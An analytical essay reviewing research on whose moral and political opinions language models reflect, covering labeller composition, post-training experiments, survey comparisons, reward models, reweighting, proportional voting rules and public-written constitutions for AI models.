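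*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other, while 165 American crowdworkers agreed with the annotators less. But the tasks involved classifying texts, not judging moral advice, and on a moral question high agreement can hide the loss of a minority's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer the fib on each of 1,000 similar prompts. Two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. A model that always picks the fib agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so it looks more reliable than a human labeller, even though its labels never record the preference of the other 40%.

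### Labellers who ask a model

People whom a developer pays for their own judgment may also be passing on a language model's. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had seen workers use language models. For the share of workers who use models, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% relied on them to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

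All of these figures concern written answers. Choosing the better of two replies takes less effort than writing one, so people may be less tempted to have an AI do it, although comparing two long answers about a legal or medical dilemma still takes effort. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because the researchers who noticed it relied mostly on a machine-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and a click involves no writing. Experienced researchers reported seeing cheating more often, which suggests that others had missed it.

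Suppose 100 labellers judge the sweater question, and 60 of them prefer the fib. If 30 of the labellers, including 18 who prefer the fib, let one model decide for them and it picks the tactful truth, the count for the fib falls from 60 to 42, and most labels now favour the truth. Since the 30 copied labels are one judgment counted 30 times, the effective number of labellers drops from 100 to about 10.

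A model's suggestions can sway labellers even when they make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task tended to anchor on them. The paper cautions that people with expert knowledge, or with ties to the community under discussion, might resist such suggestions better. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* mentioned using language models, so even the human-labelled part of a dataset can draw on models' opinions.

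## Training experiments and opinion surveys: what reaches the model

Unrepresentative labellers, prolific posters and copied essays in a corpus affect an assistant's moral advice only if training on their labels or text changes that advice. Researchers can test this by changing the training data and measuring how a model's answers change. They can also compare a finished model's answers with people's answers to a survey. This is easier to do with commercial models than a training experiment, but the results are harder to interpret.

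### Which stage of post-training changes a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' answers changed during post-training. They started with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families that had only been pretrained. They used the conversations in PRISM to build 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They saved copies of each model during training and had every copy answer each question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the subject, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

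The models' values changed most during training on example answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its answers on relevant subjects were neutral. Alpaca contains model-generated instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

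The researchers then trained the models on two public sets of preference labels, one of them Anthropic's from 2022. They describe the effect as minimal, which seems to understate it a little. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points under the usual form of RLHF and by 27 under another method, though most of the other changes they list were much smaller.

Labels had so little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in length, tone or style. To confirm this, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, direct preference optimization raised the smaller Llama model's supportive answers about immigration by 53 points. RLHF still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from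 its starting point.

Because the labels carry so little information about values, an unrepresentative group of labellers may do less damage than its small size suggests, and whoever writes the example answers may matter more. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and its neutral manner came from OpenAI's training choices. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Josh Engels and co-authors found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the result is probably not limited to small open models.

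### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides the stances they contain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of opinions directly. They took American survey questions on which two groups had different majority answers, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education and 104 by religion. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and built 11 training sets for each pair of groups, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

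They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets. Every model first learned from example answers. Some were then trained with direct preference optimization, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. GRPO has the model produce several answers to a question, scores them, and trains the model to favor those scoring above the group's average.

The researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority answer. If 120 answers match the Democratic majority and 60 match the Republican one, the Democratic share is 120/180, or 67%. On questions covered in training, the majority group had a larger share than it had in the training set, in all three models and for all three pairs of groups. On questions not covered in training, the models still moved towards the majority group, but less far.

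Part of this exaggeration could come from counting only a model's most probable answer, since a model that had learned a 60 to 40 split perfectly would then give the 60% answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found that the exaggeration remained when they used the models' full probabilities. Matching the proportions in the data would give the lowest cross-entropy loss, but a real training run may not reach that minimum. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

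The order of training mattered too. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the groups, could restore balance in any of the Llama models, however partisan it had been. Direct preference optimization on evenly split data left the models close to where they started, and restoring balance took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture. An opinion's weight can therefore depend on when it appears in training as well as how often.

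Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pick up another model's opinions from text that contains no opinions. They had models with strong leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leaning in every combination tested. If this happens at larger scale, a developer who trains on machine-written mathematics could pass another model's moral views to a new one, and searching the text for opinions would not reveal it.

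The training data consist of multiple-choice answers and represent each group only by its majority. If 51% of Republicans chose an answer, the data record it as the Republican answer. The experiment shows what models do with a known mixture of positions, but that mixture is already a simplified count of people's views.

### Training on one social group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) began by collecting ratings from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five model answers to prompts about gender, scoring every answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

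Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than points on the rating scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal with one another.

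The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the effects are fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

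GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may also be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. We can't conclude from the scores that conservatives would find a model trained on liberals' ratings more emotionally aware.

The method of combining ratings mattered more than which group gave them:

| What the developer keeps | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
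| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking the majority's. The amount of data could explain part of this. An average of three people rated each answer, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples. Participants agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, so the method that used only unanimous answers had roughly 260 of the 1,761. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves one rating per answer, as the majority rule does. That supports the researchers' view, because an average still reflects the people who were outvoted.

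Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing people fairly, since a method could greatly reduce toxicity and still give one group's views too much weight. The experiment didn't test whether models trained on every rating reflected the participants' range of opinion more closely.

### Frequency against the reliability of sources

Post-training experiments don't show what a model learns from the pretraining corpus. An ideal test would train models from scratch on text containing a moral claim, varying how many copies of the claim appear, how many people wrote them and how trustworthy those people are. The closest experiments use facts and mathematics instead of moral claims.

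*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* varied how often correct and incorrect solutions appeared in the training text of small models. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent rule, the models usually preferred the more frequent answer. With 60% of solutions following the false rule, models gave the false answer the higher probability on 72% of test problems. With 80%, they did so on 90%. Random errors had much less influence. When each problem came with one correct answer and four random errors, the correct answer made up 20% of the solutions but received about 36% of the probability.

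Most moral positions resemble the consistent rule. However, a view that many people hold for unrelated reasons and apply inconsistently might influence the model less than its frequency suggests, though nobody has tested this.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested how the kind of source affects learning by writing conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with equal numbers in each of several styles. After further training on both versions, Llama 2 preferred the facts in newspaper-style text to those in social-media-style text 61% of the time, and those in correctly spelled text to those in misspelled text about 60% of the time. If this holds for moral claims, an edited column would influence a model more than a hasty post with the same opinion.

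The models treated a source as more reliable when other text agreed with it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues attributed conflicting facts to two sets of made-up newspapers. When most of the other biographies agreed with one set, the model also favored that set on new facts. The same method could reverse the original preference for newspaper style over fiction. Copying a source's claims could therefore lead a model to treat that source as reliable during training, much as repetition outweighed better sources in the prompts Schuster and colleagues tested.

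None of these experiments varied the number of authors independently of the number of copies during pretraining. It is still unknown whether a model learns more from a thousand people who each write "white lies are harmless" in their own words than from one person whose post appears a thousand times.

### A model's own answer and its estimate of other people's

Researchers who survey models may ask for a model's own answer ("How wrong is it to tell a white lie?") or for its estimate of other people's answers ("How wrong would the average Nigerian say it is?"), and the two are easy to confuse. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out that talk of a model's opinions is shorthand, since they treat those opinions as reflections of the people who shaped the model.

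If 60% of people accept white lies, a model could accept them every time it gives its own answer and still correctly estimate the public's figure at 60%. Another model could give balanced answers of its own and badly misjudge what Nigerians think. A poll can supply a correct value only for the estimate. Whether a model's own answers should match a poll depends on what the developer is trying to achieve.

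Some studies use a third kind of question, telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. A good imitation shows that the model has learned something about the group, but an ordinary user who asks for advice will get the model's default answer.

### How models' own answers compare with the public's

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, and gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. These models are long out of date, but many later studies use the same questions and method. For each question, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the answers with the shares of people who chose them. The score is

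1 − *D*/(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of answers in order, such as four from "a great deal" to "not at all". *D* is how many steps along that order the average response would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. If the public splits evenly between the first and second of four answers and a model always gives the first, half of the responses have to move one step. *D* is then 0.5 and the score is 0.83.

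On most subjects, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change differ from each other. The table compares the scores of davinci, which was only pretrained, with those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also tuned with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
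| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was closest to liberals, but it was further from every group than the untuned one. Its answers had become so one-sided that they gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than almost any real group would give him. Across the models they tested, Santurkar and colleagues found that tuning also shifted answers towards those of educated and wealthy people. Some generally liberal models still gave conservative answers about religion.

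The score can make a group look better represented just because its members' opinions are more divided. A model that picked among four answers at random would score 0.93 with a group that split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, but only 0.65 with one that split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. This may be why ada, a small and much less capable OpenAI model, scored higher than the other eight models with all five ideological groups.

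Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference labels barely changed a model's values, while Santurkar and colleagues, using OpinionQA, found a large shift after tuning with human feedback. These results are easier to reconcile because that tuning could also include example answers, the stage at which Bhatia and colleagues saw the largest changes. The one-sidedness of text-davinci-003 in OpinionQA also matches Liu and colleagues' finding that post-training exaggerates majorities.

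Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models also tend to give one side's verdict on everyday disputes. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

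The share of verdicts in which OpenAI's models called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. For Anthropic's models, the average was 28. The gap was small when people agreed and rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models on the most divisive dilemmas. A model that always sided with the majority would produce a similar pattern, because it would be 5 points off when 95% of people agreed and 45 points off when only 55% did. Chance also widens the gap, because each dilemma has only about 32 verdicts. Even a model that matched the commenters' opinions perfectly would typically be 10 points off on an evenly split dilemma.

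The models also gave a narrower range of reasons for their verdicts than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. Each group's ten most common categories made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's, although nine categories were on both lists. Autonomy made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. But the human verdicts come from people who choose to comment on a forum about other people's quarrels, so we can't tell from the study how far either set of verdicts is from the public's.

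Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a more representative American sample from a 2015 study in which people rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios. The scenarios draw on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly their company did last year. Kirgis gave the scenarios to 21 models from six companies.

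On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. In American surveys, liberals differ from conservatives in the same direction. Kirgis also found that for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average, so making models more capable may not close the gap on its own. The human ratings were about a decade old, though, so some of the gap may reflect changes in public opinion.

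An earlier study, *AI Psychometrics*, found the opposite. The models it tested put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. It used older models and a questionnaire about moral beliefs instead of scenarios, and either difference could have affected the result. Kirgis cites work by José Luiz Nunes and co-authors in which models' answers to the questionnaire were inconsistent with their answers to the scenarios.

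Small changes in presentation can also produce large differences in models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Santurkar and colleagues checked their results with different prompt formats and answer orders. Without such checks, a comparison may measure a model's tendency to choose the first option as much as its moral judgments.

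### Estimates of moral values in 48 countries

The largest recent comparison, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), asked several of OpenAI's models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer questions about six moral values. The human survey included 90,802 people, according to *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026).

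The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in some non-Western countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they tended to overestimate people's concern for preventing harm and underestimate their concern for purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

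The original prompts were in English, which may have caused the models to underestimate non-Western moral concern. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages too, but the underestimate remained. The same pattern appeared in a test of a second theory of morality with data from 63 countries.

Some of the gap may come from how people use rating scales. If respondents in one country choose "strongly agree" more readily than those in another, a model that correctly predicted their values could still underestimate their scores. The survey was also online, so it probably overrepresents people with good internet access and more education. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that would not fully correct the imbalance.

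Other comparisons with surveys suggest that models capture a fair amount of the difference in moral views between countries. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. The best models matched the surveys closely overall, but again did better for Western regions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models did better for Western regions, and that models trained to follow instructions matched human judgments better than many earlier or smaller ones.

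That last finding seems to clash with OpinionQA, where tuning moved models away from the public, because the two studies measured different things. OpinionQA compared the spread of answers within one country, and tuning narrowed that spread. A correlation across countries mostly tests whether a model can identify differences between them, such as where divorce is more acceptable. A model can get better at this while its own answers become more uniform.

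### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models come between labellers and the finished assistant, so they should show the effect of the labels more directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA and PRISM. Yang had each model score every answer to a survey question, then converted the scores into percentages with the formula behind Bradley–Terry fitting. Yang could then compare these percentages with the share of people in each group who chose each answer.

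How well the reward models matched people overall depended mainly on which reward model was used. On PRISM, the scores for all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven reward models ranked the 60 American groups in OpinionQA in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched Southerners with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high.

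This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found in tuned models, which were closer to educated and wealthy people. One explanation is that the two studies tested different systems, and an assistant also learns from example answers and its developer's rules. The scoring method could also explain the difference. A reward model trained mainly on style may give "yes" and "no" on abortion similar scores, which would make its percentages nearly even. Groups whose members are divided would then look well represented, as they do with a model that answers at random. Yang's finding that groups with extreme political views ranked low fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

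### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Most of these comparisons found a gap between models and people, and it is tempting to blame whichever part of training seems least fair. The size of a gap can't settle the matter, because very different faults can produce the same number. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people condemn some act, and that a model condemns it about 67% of the time. Each of the following faults would be enough to cause this by itself:

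| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unequal authorship | A hundred people write 90 posts each, and 70 of them condemn the act |
| Insincere text | Everyone writes one post, but 45% of those who accept the act condemn it in public |
| Filtering | Everyone writes one sincere post, but a filter keeps condemning posts three times as often as the rest |
| Labellers | The text is a fair count, but 75% of preference labels favour the condemning answer |
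| Developer's rules | The company writes example answers that condemn the act two times in three, and the model copies that proportion |

The first three rows are based on the assumption that the model reproduces the proportions in its training text. The fourth row uses the idealised version of later training with *β* set to 1, where the labels triple the odds of a condemning answer from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%. A badly worded survey question could produce the same 67% even if training had no fault.

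Faults can also cancel out. If unequal authorship raised the share of the text condemning the act to 67%, and three-quarters of the labels favoured the answer accepting it, the model would condemn the act 40% of the time. This would match the poll exactly, although neither the text nor the labels represented people's views fairly.

The researchers behind the surveys mostly acknowledge this. Kirgis found that models from the same company gave similar answers. Post-training could explain the similarity, but so could the corpora, which companies also choose for themselves, and Kirgis says the study can't show where in training the differences arose. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that the errors probably reflect both cultural bias in the data and the way companies make chatbots "appropriate". Ceron and co-authors found a close match between corpora and models' political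 answers, but this doesn't isolate a cause either.

Comparing a model before and after post-training helps narrow down where its opinions come from. If davinci and text-davinci-003 had the same pretraining, which is uncertain, the differences between them come from post-training. Those differences could still reflect any combination of the labellers' opinions, the instructions they followed, the answers they could choose from and the examples OpenAI supplied.

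Experiments can separate causes because the researchers decide what changes. Liu and colleagues changed only the mixture of opinions, while Waight and co-authors compared different kinds of text in their retraining on Chinese state media. These studies show that the data can change a model's answers, but not how much each source contributes to the gap in a commercial assistant.

A developer could find out more by training several otherwise identical models, one with deduplicated text, another with a broader group of labellers and a third with different example answers, and then giving them all the same survey. Even this might not show how much each part of training contributes to the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of later training depends on what a model learned earlier, so a broader group of labellers could make a large difference to one model and almost none to another.

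## Ways to count more equally, and whether equal votes are the right standard

A developer can give people more equal weight without first working out how much each source of inequality affects its model. Different corrections help meet different conditions for a fair count, and some require information developers rarely have.

| Correction | Condition it helps with | What the developer needs to know |
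|---|---|---|
| Capping text per site or author | Each person counts once | Who wrote each page (the site is a rough substitute) |
| Averaging within each labeller | Each person counts once | Which labels came from the same person |
| Reweighting to population shares | The count covers everyone concerned | Labellers' traits, and how common those traits are in the population |
| Recruiting a representative sample | The count covers everyone concerned | The same, plus a way to reach people who don't volunteer |
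| Proportional voting rules | None directly, but minorities keep some influence over the result | How a fair sample of people would choose between each pair of answers |

Nothing in the table ensures that people answer the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so checking for stable answers won't reveal the difference, and the developer has to ask a clearer question.

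### Capping sites and authors

A cap on each author would work well if developers knew who wrote each post. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 prolific posters wrote 9,000 of the 10,000 posts, and a view held by 40% of people made up about 67% of the text. Keeping at most five posts per person would lower that share to 48% and raise the effective number of voters from about 123 to 623. Keeping one post per person would lower the share to exactly 40%. But even the cap of five discards 85% of the posts. Developers could instead keep all the text and train less often on each post by a prolific author, which has the same effect on the count.

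Sites are much easier to identify than authors, but a cap per site can make the count less equal. If 10,000 parents share a forum and one blogger has her own site, a limit of 100 pages per site lets the blogger contribute as many pages as all the parents together.

A cap's effect also depends on whether it limits pages or words. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from the websites of German academic institutions. Ten domains supply 36% of the text from its web pages but only 5% of the pages, so a cap on pages would hardly affect them, but a cap on words would. Users can apply either cap because the corpus includes each page's address and crawl history.

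They labelled every document for 18 properties, including quality and intended audience, but did not record its author. They also set their extraction program to leave out readers' comments. Finding authors would be hard on most of the web. Many pages have no byline, and software that extracts the main text often drops the byline when there is one. People also post under pseudonyms or use different names on different sites. A platform might be able to link several accounts to one person, but publishing those links would expose people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as someone describing an affair.

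### Reweighting labels by hand

Preference labels are easier to correct, because a developer can tell which labels came from the same person using only an anonymous code for each labeller. Suppose five people give 100 labels on prompts like the one about the ugly sweater, choosing each time between a fib and the tactful truth. Only one of the five is over 50, compared with half the population.

| Labeller | Age | Labels | For the fib | Share for the fib |
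|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | under 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Emil | under 50 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Farah | under 50 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| George | under 50 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Helen | over 50 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

1. Counting labels gives the fib 70 out of 100, or 70%.
2. Averaging within each labeller first, and then across labellers, gives (90 + 60 + 60 + 50 + 20)/5, or 56%. Dina no longer counts five times as much as Helen.
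3. Reweighting to population shares means averaging the four younger people (65%) and giving that figure the same weight as Helen's 20%. The result is 42.5%, so the tactful truth now wins.

The drawback of the last step is that Helen alone now stands for half the population, which reduces the effective number of labellers from 5 to 3.2. If the developer had instead hired an older person who chose the fib 60% of the time, the result would have been 62.5%.

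Averaging within each labeller can also weight people unequally on a particular question if it covers a whole dataset at once. Suppose one person gave 500 labels and another gave 5, and each gave one label about white lies. Dividing each label's weight by its labeller's total gives the second person's label on white lies 100 times the weight of the first person's. To count people equally on that question, the developer has to average each person's labels on that question alone.

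Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested both steps on PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They defined a lottery over panels of 145 participants using sortition, the random selection with quotas used for citizens' assemblies. Every possible panel approximately matched American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. One version of the method trained a model only on the labels of one panel drawn from the lottery. The other used everyone's labels, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn. Both versions averaged within each labeller across the dataset.

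The researchers trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had chosen in an earlier project. Models trained on the single panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the results. Models trained on weighted data ranked below them but above models trained on unweighted data, and the differences grew with model size.

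This is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute the single panel's lead over the weighted version to better representation. The weighted version's training objective is the average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so the lead may reflect which 145 people the lottery picked. The panel also included people living outside the United States, because Sana and colleagues matched it to American demographics without requiring its members to be American.

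Demographic traits are a limited guide to values. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred people's values from their judgments and grouped people by those values. These groups predicted people's ratings far better than demographic groupings of the same size did. A panel could therefore match the population on age and religion and still have unusual views on honesty. Weighting by values instead would require a good survey of how common each set of values is in the population.

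### People whom no weight can recover

Reweighting a dataset changes how much each person's contribution counts, so it cannot add the views of people who contributed nothing. Instead, analysts let the people in the dataset stand in for similar people who are missing. This works only if the two groups hold similar views once the analyst has accounted for traits such as age.

Reweighting can fail, as in the earlier example of a country with 10 million adults. In that country, 40% of adults call an act wrong, but they are one and a half times as likely as the others to write about it, so the writers split evenly. If the same is true in every age group, region and religion, reweighting by any of those traits would leave the split at 50%. The correct weights would count each defender of the act one and a half times, but a developer could learn that number only from a survey of people who don't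 write, and that survey would already have given the 40% figure.

Representative recruitment can reach people who never post, because it starts from the whole population and contacts people directly. It suits preference labels better than pretraining. If a developer interviewed 10,000 of these people and collected 5,000 words from each, the resulting 50 million words would make up only about 0.0003% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. Some people would also refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who agree.

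### Voting rules that give minorities a share

Even perfectly balanced labels can produce an assistant that gives only one answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each answer in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, but pairwise labels don't record first choices.

The comparisons do, however, set an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first will choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's share in its worst comparison. In the sweater example, 60% of people rank the fib first, 40% rank praising the effort first, and nobody ranks bluntness first. In their worst comparisons, the three answers get 60%, 40% and 0%. The proposed rule divides these figures by their total, here 100%, and uses the results as the assistant's probabilities. The assistant would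 then recommend the fib 60% of the time and praising the effort 40% of the time, matching people's first choices. The Borda count, by contrast, puts praising the effort first.

The match is usually less exact, because populations with different first choices can produce identical pairwise results. Kim and colleagues prove that with *M* answers, no method based on pairwise results can guarantee every answer more than 2/*M* of its fair share, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers.

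In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the film that standard RLHF chose beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but standard RLHF never recommended some films that people ranked first. The proportional rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, but the rule gave every film at least 49% of its fair share.

The results for language models were weaker. On simulated preferences among ten colours, the proportional rule gave the worst-represented colour 9% of its fair share, while direct preference optimization gave it none. The proportional rule's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization. On a second dataset, in which GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, proportionality improved by about 1 percentage point for one kind of preference and 12 points for another.

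Kim and colleagues also prove that proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If one answer beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, a majoritarian rule must always give that answer, so people with other first choices have no influence. A developer therefore has to choose one principle or compromise between them. A practical drawback of proportional answers is that each user sees only one. If 40% of people hold the minority view, four users in ten would receive the minority's advice without learning that most people disagree. An answer that explained both views might serve all users better.

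Developers who prefer majority rule can build it into training too. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training penalties designed to match two classical voting rules. The Copeland rule counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. The Kemeny penalty is close to 1 for each label that the scores contradict and close to 0 for each label they match. In the sweater example, both rules would put the fib first.

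In simulations with five to nine options, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting often failed to choose the option that beat each of the others by majority vote. The Kemeny penalty always chose it, while the Copeland penalty was less reliable when the options were nearly tied. An and colleagues gave each option its own score and used no human labels or language models, so nobody yet knows how well the penalties would work in a real assistant.

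### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask people to vote on general principles instead of individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt, a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

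This process comes closer to a fair count than ordinary labelling, since people of many kinds voted on the same written statements and nobody could gain much weight by working faster. However, the researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would cause little bias, given that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% may have had different views, and the assistant could affect them too.

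Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second, so a statement needed support in both groups to score well. Suppose the groups have 650 and 350 members. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller has 76% support overall and a score of 0.45. A statement with 75% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.56. To enter the constitution, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which it would get with roughly 85% support in each group.

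*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring method partly addresses this, since a small group that strongly disagrees can block a statement. However, it gives each member of the smaller group more influence than each member of the larger one. The method still satisfies May's anonymity condition, because it forms the groups from the votes themselves.

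Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, and the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

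On OpinionQA, though, the public's model scored 2 to 3 points lower for every American political group, meaning its answers were less like theirs. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If the public wants an assistant that doesn't give opinions, following the public's rules will make its answers less like the ones people give in polls.

In a later trial, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, subjects on which a fair count would matter most. Researchers and models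 studied the rankings and proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

The public gave advice, but OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism that the company is still investing in. Consultation of this kind would not meet the objections in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website. The article criticises Anthropic's constitution for placing the company above everyone else and argues that legislatures and treaties should settle some questions, such as whether to use AI to pick bombing targets.

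Even binding votes on principles would leave a lot undecided, because someone or something has to apply the principles. Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list of principles to pairs of answers. In one, a language model judged each pair using the whole list. In the other, each principle counted as a vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time.

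### The case for equal votes

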